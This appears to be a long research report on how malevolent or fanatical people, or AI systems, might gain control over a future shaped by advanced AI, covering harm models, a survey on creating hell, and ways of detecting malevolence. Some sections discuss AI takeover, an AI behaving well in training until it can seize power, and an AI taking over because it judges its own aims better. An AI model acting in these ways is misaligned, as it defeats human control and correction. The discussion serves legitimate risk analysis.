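Changing the features that were found by their labels made the model describe itself as darker but did not change its choices in the scenarios. A plain instruction had a far larger effect than either change to the activations. A person's score is useful because it predicts how they will behave next month, among other people and in other moods, but a model's score only describes the character it is playing at the moment, which one sentence can replace. So a model that scores 2.2 for psychopathy is not psychopathic in the way that a person who scores 2.2 is. The scenarios are also a weak guide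 to how a model would behave, because it only picks a number from 1 to 5 and its choice affects no one.

Berg and Lulla report an effect on the scenarios of more than ten standard deviations, which would be implausibly large in psychology. The figure is so large because they compared five nearly identical runs of one model. The actual change was 0.77 points. They also found that none of their changes made the model more deceptive, and suggest that exploitation and deception may have separate mechanisms. But on their main test of lying, even instructing the model to act Machiavellian made no difference, so the test may be poor at detecting lies. When they weakened the dark features, which should have made the model kinder, it approved of pointless harm in 40% of dilemmas, up from 20%. Some of the effects may therefore come from disrupting the model, whether the features are strengthened or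 weakened.

The tests are most informative about how easily a model's character changes. An owner who can retrain a model could make it cruel with a few dozen training examples.

### Davidson's comparison

In a note for Forethought, Davidson considers whether it would be worse for a human or an AI to seize the world. He starts by comparing an average human with an average AI, and expects the AI to be kinder. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from behaving badly. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can watch them far more closely than parents can watch a child. He finds current models more humble, cooperative and kind than most people.

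Agents that seize the world are probably worse than average. At first sight, this favours the human over the AI. We know roughly what humans want, which is mostly things like love, friendship and games. We know much less about what future AI will want, so its values could be much better than ours or much worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how this uncertainty could reverse the ranking. Each agent has a score for how good its values are. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI scores follow one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If only agents that score below −2 seize power, the AI systems that do so average −2.9 and the humans average −2.4, so the AI systems that seize power have worse values even though AI systems have better values on average.

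Davidson thinks that whether an agent seizes power depends less on its ultimate goals than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI that wanted everyone to flourish might take over to bring that about. If an AI seizes power, that mainly shows that its developers failed to make it accept human control. They may still have succeeded in giving it decent values.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the agents who seize power are the 2.3% with the least respect for rules, and that respect for rules has a correlation of .7 with good values in humans but only .3 in AI. The humans who seize power would then average −1.7 on good values, and the AI systems −0.4. If the human correlation stays at .7, the AI systems have better values on average as long as their correlation is below about .56.

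Dark traits are the main reason to expect a high correlation between seizing power and malevolence in humans. Davidson thinks a person who seized power for himself and a small group would probably be self-obsessed, with the callousness and manipulativeness that go with it. He also thinks humans are more likely than AI to do evil things out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien values would have no such motives, and developers will try to avoid training AI to have them. However, a ruler who already has everything may have less reason to mistreat people.

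His other argument is that humans are less competent. A human ruler might blunder into a disastrous exchange of threats that a superintelligent AI would avoid. He calls this a very big deal, but says a human who followed an AI's advice would do equally well. Since anyone who seized the world would presumably have excellent AI advice, the comparison depends even more on dark traits. A human without those traits would be a fairly ordinary person who wanted ordinary things.

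Davidson says he is "leaning towards" thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought note drew the opposite conclusion from the same arguments.

### Would an AI's good values survive?

Several of the objections in that discussion concern the correlation between how likely an AI is to seize power and how bad its values would be if it did. One commenter thought that the difficulty of alignment affects both, because if training fails to make an AI accept control, it has probably failed in other ways as well.

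An AI that had learned to ignore rules might also have worse values, because bad traits seem to come together in language models, as they do in people. In fine-tuning experiments, training on one bad habit made some models worse in many other ways, and training on Machiavellian answers raised their scores for psychopathy. This is weak evidence, because the effect varied a great deal from model to model, and writing nasty answers is very different from taking over the world.

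Another commenter doubted that good behaviour in training is evidence of a very capable AI's values. They argued that such an AI would behave well until it could take over, whatever it wanted, because bad behaviour would get it corrected. Someone else compared Claude, Anthropic's model, to a covert narcissist who acts kindly to be liked. Davidson replied that he would expect Claude to stay kind even if it knew it had complete power over someone. Another reader added that an agent who plays a kind role in every situation is kind. That seems right for the situations researchers can test, but they can't test how an AI would behave if it ruled the world.

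Future training may also differ from the kind that made current models pleasant. Davidson says developers are running out of internet text and will probably rely more on tasks that a computer can set and mark, such as programming. These tasks reward an AI for planning well, using resources efficiently and finishing on time, but not for being kind. He suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them.

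An AI that had mainly learned to finish tasks might waste most of the future. It would not obviously be cruel.

### Wasted value and suffering

Two people who agree about everything so far can still disagree about which takeover is worse if one cares most about wasted value and the other about suffering.

The case for preferring human control over AI control is fairly strong if the worry is waste. Reinforcement learning has often given AI systems goals that their trainers didn't intend, and one commenter expected such goals to become harder for humans to understand as the systems grew more complex. Many possible goals would lead to human extinction. Almost no competent human wants that, and even a tyrant usually wants other people around to love or fear him.

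Others doubted that this would save many lives. No human has ever had total power, and past conquerors needed followers. One reader suggested that a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might kill more than 95% of humanity. A dictator might also come to prefer AI companions to human ones. The reply was that survivors could still recover one day, whereas extinction is permanent. But they could recover only if the ruler or his system can eventually fall, which a lock-in would prevent.

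One commenter similarly argued that a cruel dictator would mostly hurt the people near him and wouldn't care what happened in other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well. But the dictator would have to let people live in those galaxies, and one who wanted to live for as long as physics permits might prefer to strip the galaxies for energy.

If the worry is suffering, AI systems compare favourably with the people who might control them. Power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all pursue them. Hurting people doesn't serve such a wide range of goals. A commenter listed human motives for doing so, including revenge, envy, religious dogma, ideas of justice and sexual desire, and thought an AI would lack most of them unless humans put them there. An indifferent AI could still cause suffering as a by-product, for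 instance by running huge numbers of programs that can suffer.

Suppose that a flourishing future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, a future under an ordinary selfish dictator is worth 10, and a future under a sadist is worth −1,000. A human takeover is then worse than extinction, on average, if more than about 1% of the people who might seize power are sadists. If a future under a sadist is instead worth −100, the threshold is about 9%. No data show whether the real share is above either threshold. Someone who cared only about suffering would prefer extinction at any share above zero.

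This comparison assumes that the AI is indifferent. An AI more like us would probably waste less, because it would share some of our values, but it would also be more likely to have learned revenge and cruelty. The worst case may be an AI that a malevolent person trained to share their hatreds and then lost control of, because it would have human reasons to hurt people without the human weaknesses that have eventually stopped every tyrant so far.

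## How much of the risk depends on which humans gain power?

Malevolent people probably account for much of the risk of extreme suffering, but for less of the risk that humanity dies out or wastes its future. Their share of the risk depends on how much harm an ordinary person would do with the same power, which nobody has measured, and on whether one person rules or many do. Ordinary people may not be very safe either. In a six-country survey, more than 10% of respondents in each country consistently said we should create hell if it didn't exist.

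### A sum with two unknowns

Suppose that one person will control very powerful AI. Let p be the chance that this person is malevolent, M the harm we should expect from a malevolent ruler, and O the harm we should expect from an ordinary one. The total expected harm is pM + (1 − p)O, and the share of it that comes from malevolent rulers is:

pM / (pM + (1 − p)O)

Suppose p is 4%, roughly the share of psychopaths among one-in-a-million leaders if psychopathy helps slightly in gaining power. If M is 100 and O is 1, malevolent rulers account for about 81% of the expected harm. If O is 10, they account for only 29%. A malevolent ruler does far more harm than an ordinary one in both cases, but ordinary rulers are 24 times as likely, so malevolent rulers account for most of the risk only if each does more than 24 times as much harm.

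A higher p lowers that threshold. If p is 21%, the figure for a correlation of .3 between psychopathy and gaining power, a malevolent ruler would need to be only about four times as harmful. p also depends on how the ruler gains power, and is presumably higher for a coup than for an inheritance.

Nobody has measured M or O. Past dictators needed human soldiers and clerks, so their actions are weak evidence of what dictators would do without that need. The contrast between Stalin and his successors suggests that M can be many times as large as O, but it is one of the most extreme contrasts on record.

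The formula also overstates what we would gain by keeping malevolent people out, because somebody else would rule instead. Replacing every malevolent ruler with an ordinary one reduces expected harm by p(M − O). If M is 100 and O is 10, expected harm falls from 13.6 to 10, a reduction of 26%, which is slightly less than the 29% share the formula gives. The overstatement is larger when M and O are closer together.

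### Extinction, lost value and suffering

A ruler can be terrible in one way and fairly average in another, so a single value for M and a single value for O leave out a lot. The table shows the calculation separately for each kind of harm. It keeps p at 4%, and all the values of M and O are invented.

| Kind of harm | M | O | Malevolent share | Reduction if ordinary people ruled instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
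| Chance of extinction | 10% | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of the best possible future lost | 95% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| Suffering, if ordinary rulers cause little | 1,000 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| Suffering, if ordinary rulers cause a lot as a by-product | 1,000 | 100 | 29% | 26% |

The chance of extinction can't exceed 100%, which limits how much more dangerous a malevolent ruler can be than an ordinary one. If an ordinary ruler has a 5% chance of causing extinction, a malevolent one is at most 20 times as dangerous, and malevolent rulers account for at most 45% of the risk. They could account for most of it if ordinary rulers were very careful. For example, if the chance were 0.1% for an ordinary ruler and 10% for a malevolent one, the malevolent share would be 81%. How much the risk of extinction depends on who gains power is therefore mainly a matter of how careful ordinary rulers would be, and the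 pressure of a race could make them careless.

Lost value has a similar limit, since a ruler can't lose more than the whole future. (Counting suffering as negative value could put the loss above 100%, but suffering has its own rows in the table.) Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value we could achieve, unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to find the best ones. If that is right, a decent ruler with slightly mistaken ideas might also lose most of the value, in which case keeping malevolent people out of power would barely reduce the loss.

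The amount of suffering a ruler could cause has no comparable limit. A sadist with advanced AI could produce as much as his resources allow, while an ordinary ruler has no reason to want any. Of the harms considered here, suffering is the one most likely to come mainly from malevolent rulers. But an ordinary ruler might also run huge numbers of programs that suffer, because the programs were useful, and malevolent rulers would then account for a much smaller share of the suffering.

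The average for malevolent rulers could also come almost entirely from a few of them. Suppose one malevolent ruler in ten is a sadist who causes 10,000 units of suffering, while the other nine cause 1 unit each, like ordinary rulers. M is still about 1,000, but nearly all the extra suffering comes from 0.4% of rulers. A test that detected callous people but missed sadists would then do little to reduce suffering.

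Harm also depends on how long a ruler's choices last. If an ordinary ruler let people change course after 50 years and a malevolent one stayed in power for 5,000, the malevolent ruler would do a hundred times as much harm in total, even if both did equal harm each year. Malevolent people may be more likely to want to lock in their choices, but a well-meaning ruler who was sure of being right might want to do so too.

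### One ruler, nine rulers or everyone

The calculation so far has assumed a sole ruler. The next table compares some other arrangements, assuming that participants are chosen at random. Its last column shows the same calculation for a danger that 15% of people pose.

| Form of control | If 4% are dangerous | If 15% are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ruler | 4% chance of dangerous rule | 15% |
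| Three rulers, deciding by majority | 0.5% chance | 6% |
| Nine rulers, deciding by majority | 0.001% chance | 0.6% |
| Nine rulers who can each act alone | 31% chance that at least one is dangerous | 77% |
| Resources divided among everyone | 4% of resources in dangerous hands | 15% |

Requiring a majority reduces the risk so much because several people would all have to be malevolent. The chance that five particular people are all malevolent is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine, so the chance of a malevolent majority is about one in 90,000.

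The same nine people are much more dangerous if each controls a weapon that could kill everyone, because a single malevolent person could then do so. So adding people makes a group safer if they have to agree before they act, and more dangerous if each can act alone.

Dividing resources among everyone replaces a 4% chance that malevolent people control everything with a certainty that they control 4% of resources. This is clearly better for preserving value, because the other 96% can still be used well. But it may not reduce expected suffering, which would stay the same if sadists cause suffering in proportion to what they own.

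*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that fanatics who controlled just 1% of the accessible universe could cause astronomical suffering. It cites forecasters on Metaculus, who in January 2026 gave a 74% chance that no single actor would dominate after transformative AI. In such a world, a cruel regime might last indefinitely, because defence might be much easier than attack, and its neighbours might not care enough to intervene anyway.

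Another advantage of division is that people can bargain. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the happy civilisations, and hardly values other people's simulations at all.

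If they act separately, each fills his own galaxy with copies of himself. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gives up a galaxy worth 1,000 to him and gains a million galaxies worth 1 each, which leaves everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards. A sole ruler with the same tastes and all million galaxies would have nobody to bargain with, so he would fill every galaxy with copies of himself. Everyone in this example has the same character, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from whether control is divided or held by one person.

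The agreement would need enforcing, since anyone who secretly broke it would gain. It would also work only if the owners wanted things that others could live with. If 4% of the owners were sadists, they would have 40,000 galaxies. The rest could offer them resources to leave those galaxies empty, but that would reward people for threatening to create suffering. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if people carried out such threats, the future could lose much of its value or be worse than nothing. It also points out that a majority might ban the best things, much as most rich countries have banned MDMA.

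### When the rulers are not independent

The tiny figure for nine rulers assumes that each member's character is independent of the others'. That is rarely true of a real government, because somebody picks the members. Suppose that 90% of the time the selection process is decent, and 1% of the people it picks are malevolent. The other 10% of the time it rewards ruthlessness, and 31% of the people it picks are malevolent. The average is still 4%, but the chance of a malevolent majority rises to about 1.1%. That is roughly a thousand times the figure for independent members, and almost all of it comes from the cases where selection rewards ruthlessness.

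The calculation also assumes that the nine decide by voting. There is a 31% chance that at least one of them is malevolent, and that person may bribe, frighten or kill the others. If a malevolent member took over in more than about 13% of those cases, nine rulers would be more dangerous than one ruler drawn at random.

In mid-1924, a few months after Lenin's death, the Soviet party's ruling committee (the Politburo) had seven full members. By the end of 1940, Stalin was the only one alive. The state had executed four of the others, one had shot himself expecting arrest, and a Soviet agent had murdered Leon Trotsky in Mexico.

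A council therefore protects people only if no member can remove the rest. If one can, the council mostly delays rule by whoever is best at removing colleagues, and p for that person is probably well above 4%.

### How many people would create a hell?

A low O assumes that ordinary people would do little harm with great power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that tested one reason to doubt this. Adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia answered questions about eternal punishment. In one item, they rated their agreement that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

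The headline figures count only respondents who met three conditions. They had to agree, and to choose "Forever", the last of 11 options, when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain. They also had to say on a separate question that at least 1% of humanity, more than 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14% of respondents met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

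Another item asked whether respondents would create such a system themselves if they could. Under the same conditions, the rates were 7 to 11% in the first three countries and 16 to 23% in the others. A quarter of all respondents thought that at least 7% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

These figures come from 1,084 people, about a third of the 3,082 who took part. The researchers removed anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also removed people whose answers contradicted each other, such as someone who said that 80% of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60% deserves endless pain. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents remained after these exclusions.

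Excluding two-thirds of a sample can distort it, but the share meeting all three conditions changed little when the researchers dropped the attention checks. A stricter sample of 748 people gave slightly less punitive results.

Random clicking can't explain the results. Someone who answered at random would agree with the first item three times in seven, choose "Forever" one time in eleven, and almost always pick at least 1% on the slider. If every respondent had answered this way, about 4% would have met all three conditions. Someone who always chose the most extreme answer would also meet them, but would be removed for saying both that 100% of people deserve happiness and that 100% deserve torment.

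The samples are a bigger weakness. If the six countries had contributed equally, each would have about 180 people and a margin of error of around 5 percentage points. The respondents were also paid to answer online surveys. The American and British figures come from one recruitment website and those for the other countries from another. On the first site, 39% of American respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on the second, which is closer to the share in the American population. So the survey is poor evidence about differences between countries. The Chinese sample was mostly non-religious and still had a high rate, which suggests that belief in hell isn't the main explanation.

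It is also unclear what people thought they were agreeing to. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met the last condition as well. Some may have seen hell as a deterrent and hoped that nobody would go there. "Evil people" could mean a few mass murderers or everyone outside one's own religion, and its meaning may have varied between languages despite professional translation.

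The researchers suspect that many respondents read the question quickly and took it as a chance to condemn evil people. They reply that powerful AI could make creating a hell as easy as answering a survey, since the AI would ask what its owner wanted and then do it. That seems right for a ruler who gives the order and never reconsiders it. But most rulers would have longer to think than a respondent paid per survey, and an adviser or the AI could ask whether they meant it.

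Researchers could test this better by asking the same people again a month later, describing one particular prisoner after ten thousand years of pain, and offering permanent imprisonment as an alternative. Until then, the survey is weak evidence that 15% of people would really create a hell. It is stronger evidence that the wish is not confined to sadists. Wanting to create hell correlated only .25 with scores on a sadism questionnaire, so most of the variation has other sources.

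### What the survey does to the sum

If 15% of potential rulers did hold this wish, the chance that a majority of nine independent rulers would share it is about 0.6%. That is 500 times the chance of a malevolent majority if 4% of potential rulers are malevolent, although the wish is less than four times as common. At 25%, the highest rate in the survey, the chance would be about 5%. It would be higher if the nine came from the same movement or had fought the same enemy.

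They would also have to agree on whom to punish, which makes the largest hells less likely. Five people with different lists of enemies might agree to punish only a few notorious murderers. But each might also accept the others' lists in return for support for their own.

The wish for a hell also matters when there is a sole ruler, because it raises O. In the earlier case, malevolent rulers do 100 units of harm, ordinary rulers do 1, and the malevolent share is 81%. If 15% of the ordinary rulers want a hell, and those who create one also do 100 units of harm, the malevolent share falls to 63% when one in ten of those who want a hell create one, 33% when half do, and 21% when all do. How much of the risk of suffering comes from malevolent people could therefore depend on how seriously ordinary people mean what they say about punishment.

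### How punishment could become limitless

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not their suffering does any good. Most people are retributivists to some extent. They want a murderer to go to prison even if he is no longer dangerous and nobody would hear about the sentence. But ordinary retributivism usually covers only a few serious wrongdoers and doesn't demand extreme or permanent pain.

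Ideological fanaticism can remove both limits. A fanatic may see everyone who disagrees as a wrongdoer and think no punishment is too harsh for an enemy of God or the people. In the survey, the wish to create hell correlated at .26 to .37 with several items on fanaticism, slightly more than with sadism. The strongest correlation was with the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core beliefs, whether or not other people agree. Some of these correlations may come from respondents who tend to agree with any statement.

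The obvious objection is that religions that teach about hell leave it to God. The researchers know of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans build one, and most would probably call the idea blasphemous. Many Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the damned cease to exist.

The researchers worry that a fanatic with superintelligent AI might want to make scripture come true. In one small-scale precedent, the Islamic State fought hard for Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. An AI that was too eager to please might even create a hell without being ordered to, if its owner expected paradise to include a view of the damned, as Thomas Aquinas taught.

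Secular people have similar wishes. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky begins his book *Behave* with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive in unbearable pain, though he is firm that he would never want to act on it. Secular regimes have also tortured prisoners for longer and more severely than confessions or deterrence required.

Such a regime might never run out of people to punish. In a "purity spiral", members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by taking increasingly extreme positions. Someone who proposes only executing enemies then looks weak, and more and more people count as enemies. Something like this happened during the Terror in the French Revolution and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Both movements eventually turned on many of their own supporters and then lost momentum, but a regime with AI police might not need supporters, so it might be able to continue.

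### Who would have to show what

People who think that malevolent individuals matter most have their strongest case on suffering. If the chance that a ruler is malevolent (p) is 4%, they would need to show that a malevolent ruler causes more than 24 times as much suffering as an ordinary one, or that the routes to power favor dark traits strongly enough that a smaller ratio would do. They would also need to show that ordinary people's wish for endless punishment mostly disappears once they can act on it. For extinction, they would need to show that ordinary rulers would be careful even when they feared losing a race.

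The case for putting fanatical belief first starts with how common fanatics are. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* roughly estimates that 500 million to a billion people, or 6 to 12% of humanity, are ideological fanatics, based mainly on surveys of support for ideological violence. Suppose that 4% of possible rulers are malevolent, 9% are fanatics without dark traits, and 87% are neither. If each ruler in the first two groups would do 100 units of harm and each in the last would do 1, the fanatics account for 65% of the expected harm and the malevolent rulers for 29%.

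But few fanatics are close to power. By the same essay's count, clearly fanatical governments control about 0.5% of the world economy. If we use that figure instead of 9%, the fanatics' share falls to about 9%. Anyone who holds this view would have to show that sincere fanatics can gain control of advanced AI and would stay fanatical after winning. The researchers judge that the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had strong dark traits too, so there are few cases to test this on.

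A sociologist commenting on the essay objected that the danger also lies in confident, mainstream views that seem neutral and rational. The sociologist drew on Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, who thought that modern reason could shrink to only calculation and become a tool of domination. One co-author replied that the Nazis rejected Enlightenment values from the start and kept only the technology.

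That seems a good answer about the Nazis, but not about every case. Another commenter thought that British Empire officials had used classical liberal ideas to justify doing nothing about major famines. The formula would count such officials as ordinary rulers, so their record is a reason not to set O too low.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, thinks ordinary selfishness will shape the future because people with aligned AI will mostly use it to increase their own consumption. A typical American household spends about 3% of its budget on gifts and charity, and people today are many times richer than their ancestors but not obviously more generous. If AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive or cheaper to train, Barnett expects that many people would accept it. He also expects that they wouldn't pay for an AI that worked for all sentient beings, for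 the same reason that employers don't hire people to work for someone else.

In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus calls Barnett's prediction about consumption plausible but doubts that it would lead to suffering on the largest scale, because most people care a little about animals and strangers, and better technology should let them act on that concern while giving up little. A commenter replied that cruelty might still be useful, for instance if the best way to align AI systems involved brainwashing them or causing them pain.

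A commenter raised a different objection to a related argument Barnett made in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. The commenter thought that nearly all moral value would come from people trying to create it, rather than from consumption that happened to do some good. The formula for malevolent rulers shows how this could work. If people spent 3% of all resources on doing good, and this did 100 times as much good per unit as ordinary consumption, that 3% would produce about three-quarters of the value.

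The same reasoning applies to harm, because a few people who try to cause suffering could outweigh a great many who cause it by accident. Barnett would have to show that the accidental suffering is large enough to outweigh the deliberate suffering. It could be if the future economy runs on minds that suffer and preventing their suffering stays expensive. Factory farming shows that ordinary people will accept suffering on a huge scale, but not that they would still accept it if preventing it cost almost nothing.

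The most pessimistic position is that no human's values would make total power safe. This is most plausible for the risk of lost value, because small mistakes may forfeit most of the value the future could have. Its defenders would have to show that even a kind ruler with excellent advice and plenty of time would miss the narrow range of very good futures. Forethought's essay gives a reason to doubt this. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them.

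In the essay, Forethought places more hope in many people than in a single wise ruler. It thinks humanity would most likely reach a very good future if some people came to the right moral view and then traded with everyone else. They could do this only if they had something to trade.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reached a similar conclusion because values change. Nobody can guarantee that a kind ruler will stay kind, and people can correct him later only if they still have some power of their own. The commenter therefore sees keeping a ruler benevolent and ensuring that others share his power as the same problem.

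## Can malevolent people be identified before they gain power?

Malevolent people can sometimes be identified before they gain power, but not reliably, especially when they are clever and know that someone is testing them. The best evidence probably comes from people who know the candidate well, particularly former subordinates who no longer have anything to fear. No existing test is accurate enough to justify barring someone from power on its result alone, except perhaps for a few extremely dangerous posts. But even a mediocre test could help decide whom to investigate more closely.

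Althaus and Baumann proposed developing "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, meaning tests that a person couldn't pass by lying. They wanted to test heads of government, chief executives, and the people whose feedback might one day train very powerful AI systems. Four years later, *What is malevolence?* reported that no such measure existed.

### How well do people judge character unaided?

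One reason to use tests is that people can't easily spot malevolence. Althaus and Baumann collected examples of statesmen who failed to spot it. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler's sincerity for far too long. Churchill later said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Harry Truman had the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements.

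These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of the remarks may have been diplomatic, and people remember bad misjudgements better than accurate judgements. Churchill, for instance, had warned against Hitler for years. Predicting whether a ruler will keep a treaty is also different from judging his character, since a cruel leader might keep a treaty that is useful to him, and even a fairly decent one might break his word.

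Systematic evidence suggests that people judge dark traits much better in someone they know well. *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports* (Rico-Bordera, Pineda et al., 2024) combined 24 studies that compared people's self-ratings with other people's ratings of them. In one of these studies, other Facebook users rated 145 American students. Their ratings correlated at only .09 with the students' own scores for psychopathy, .12 for Machiavellianism and .18 for narcissism. Ratings by friends and partners matched self-ratings much more closely. Most voters know a candidate only through a screen, so their judgments are probably closer to those of the Facebook users.

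Althaus and Baumann argue that many people suspected Hitler, Mao and Stalin of malevolence, but that this never became common knowledge because supporters could dismiss any accusation as slander. A trusted test might have settled the matter, though that seems too hopeful in Hitler's case. A court had convicted him of treason for trying to overthrow the state in 1923, and he had published his hatreds in a book, yet millions voted for him. Those voters might also have forgiven a bad test result or blamed it on his enemies.

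### Questionnaires

People can fake their answers on a questionnaire if they can guess which ones look good. In *How much can people fake on the dark triad?*, Walker, Double and colleagues (2022) combined experiments in which people tried to make a good impression. The participants' psychopathy scores fell by 0.40 standard deviations on average.

In *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, Walker and MacCann (2024) gave questionnaires to 834 students. Some answered honestly, others imagined applying for a job they badly wanted, and the rest imagined trying to avoid a job. On a callousness scale from 1 to 4, the honest group averaged 1.66, the eager applicants 1.47, and the students avoiding a job 3.58. The eager applicants scored only slightly lower than the honest group, but most people have little callousness to hide. The students avoiding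 a job scored high because they understood what the questions measured, and a callous person who understands them equally well could score 1.47.

People try to hide only some dark traits. *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bojana Dinić and Irena Boskovic in which 104 Serbians, mostly young women, answered once honestly and once as if applying for a job. As applicants, they lowered their scores for psychopathy and sadism but raised their scores for narcissism, presumably because it looked like confidence. Their Machiavellianism scores stayed the same. A job applicant's high narcissism score may therefore reflect only a desire to get the job.

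Psychologists have tried to make personality tests harder to fake. Forced-choice questionnaires ask people to choose between statements that sound about equally good or bad. Other tests measure reaction times, and *Lying on the Dissection Table* reports that researchers have found less faking on these than on ordinary questionnaires. But a test that is hard to fake can still measure character poorly. Althaus and Baumann looked briefly at personality tests that rely on performance instead of self-description, and concluded that the few that exist seem to have low validity.

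Honest answers about personality give some information about how dangerous a person is. *Psychopathy and dangerousness* (Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo) combined results from ten meta-analyses with about 77,000 participants and found a correlation of .28 between psychopathy and outcomes such as violence, aggression and reoffending. If both follow bell curves, a person above the median for psychopathy has a 59% chance of being above the median for dangerousness, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

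The link was stronger for questionnaires than for ratings by trained assessors. This may be partly because someone who admits to callousness on one questionnaire will also admit to aggression on the next. These outcomes are also a poor guide to patient, law-abiding people, who may never hit anyone or go to prison.

### Interviews checked against records

The PCL-R makes lying harder because the assessor checks the interview against the person's files. But a successful person's file may contain only degrees and promotions, so Babiak also used colleagues' accounts in his study of managers. The study shows that this method can identify some people who are neither criminals nor failures. It doesn't show how many the method missed.

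Questionnaires and trained assessors can also pick out different people. Their scores for the callous, manipulative side of psychopathy have sometimes shared less than 3% of their variance.

Assessors can be biased towards the side that hires them. In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues hired more than a hundred forensic experts to score the same offenders' files. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher PCL-R scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. An assessor hired by a political party to examine its own leader, or a rival, would face far more pressure to give the result the party wanted.

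### Ratings by people who know the candidate

Other people's ratings are harder for a candidate to control than self-ratings. In the studies that Rico-Bordera and colleagues combined, the two correlated at .47 for psychopathy, .44 for narcissism and .41 for Machiavellianism. For psychopathy and Machiavellianism, the correlation was higher when the rater knew the person better.

Agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings gives a rough idea of their accuracy. If both kinds of psychopathy ratings were equally accurate and had unrelated errors, each would have a correlation of about .69 with the trait (the square root of .47, their correlation with each other). The true figure is probably lower, because some people mislead both themselves and their friends. Most of these ratings also came from friends, relatives and partners in research where nothing was at stake. Only one of the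 24 studies measured sadism, so almost nothing is known about how well acquaintances can detect the trait that matters most for extreme suffering.

*An other perspective on personality*, a meta-analysis of personality ratings in general, found that ratings by other people predicted job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

But friends can lie too. Walker and MacCann asked half of their students to rate a friend instead of themselves. Students who wanted the friend to get a job lowered the friend's callousness score by 0.86 standard deviations, while those who wanted the job for themselves lowered their own by only 0.30. A candidate's allies would have the same incentive to lie, and subordinates might be too frightened to be honest.

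An investigator could reduce these problems by choosing the raters herself, including people who left on bad terms, and never showing the candidate their answers. She should also look at how much the raters disagree. If ten admirers rate a man 1 out of 5 for cruelty and five former assistants rate him 5, his average of 2.3 looks unremarkable despite the sharp split between the two groups. The assistants might simply hold a grudge, so she would have to ask them what he did.

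### Background checks and staged tests

Governments can be intrusive when vetting people for sensitive posts. For a top-secret clearance in the United States, investigators may interview a candidate's former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, review psychiatric records, and sometimes use a lie detector. Althaus and Baumann suggest treating tests of malevolence similarly.

There seem to be no good figures on how often such checks detect dark traits. Investigators mainly look for debts, lies, crimes and foreign contacts, so they should be better at catching reckless people than careful ones. Even someone with a lot to hide can pass. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

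Some police forces secretly test officers with staged temptations, such as a bag of cash that the officer is supposed to hand in. These tests are hard to fake because officers don't know when they are being tested. But someone who wants to rise to the top of the organisation has a good reason to hand in the cash every time.

### Bodies and brains

Althaus and Baumann hope that brain scans might one day show whether someone feels pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of others in pain. There are some early signs that people with malevolent traits respond differently physically. In *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* (2023), for example, Buckels, Williams and colleagues linked both traits to weaker startle reactions. But even a real difference between group averages can be of little use for judging one person.

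A scanner also needs examples to learn from. Researchers could compare diagnosed psychopaths with other people, but as Althaus and Baumann point out, most diagnosed psychopaths are unlike the undetected ones. The scanner might therefore learn to recognise impulsiveness or the effects of years in prison instead of psychopathy.

People may be able to fool brain scans too. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used scans to detect whether people were lying about a date that was important to them. The method worked for everyone at first, but for only a third of them when they secretly made tiny finger and toe movements at the right moments.

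A brain scan could also flag the wrong people. Doctors who practise acupuncture respond less than other people to pictures of needles going into skin, presumably because they are used to it. A surgeon or a soldier might look callous on a scan for the same reason.

The main obstacle to identifying malevolent people with MRI is accuracy rather than cost. A scanner can cost as much as $3 million, which is trivial compared with the damage a malevolent head of state can do.

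### Language models

A language model could read far more of what a person has written or said than any investigator could. In *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language*, older software scored the words people chose to describe themselves. These scores correlated with questionnaire scores at .35 for psychopathy and narcissism, and at .19 for Machiavellianism.

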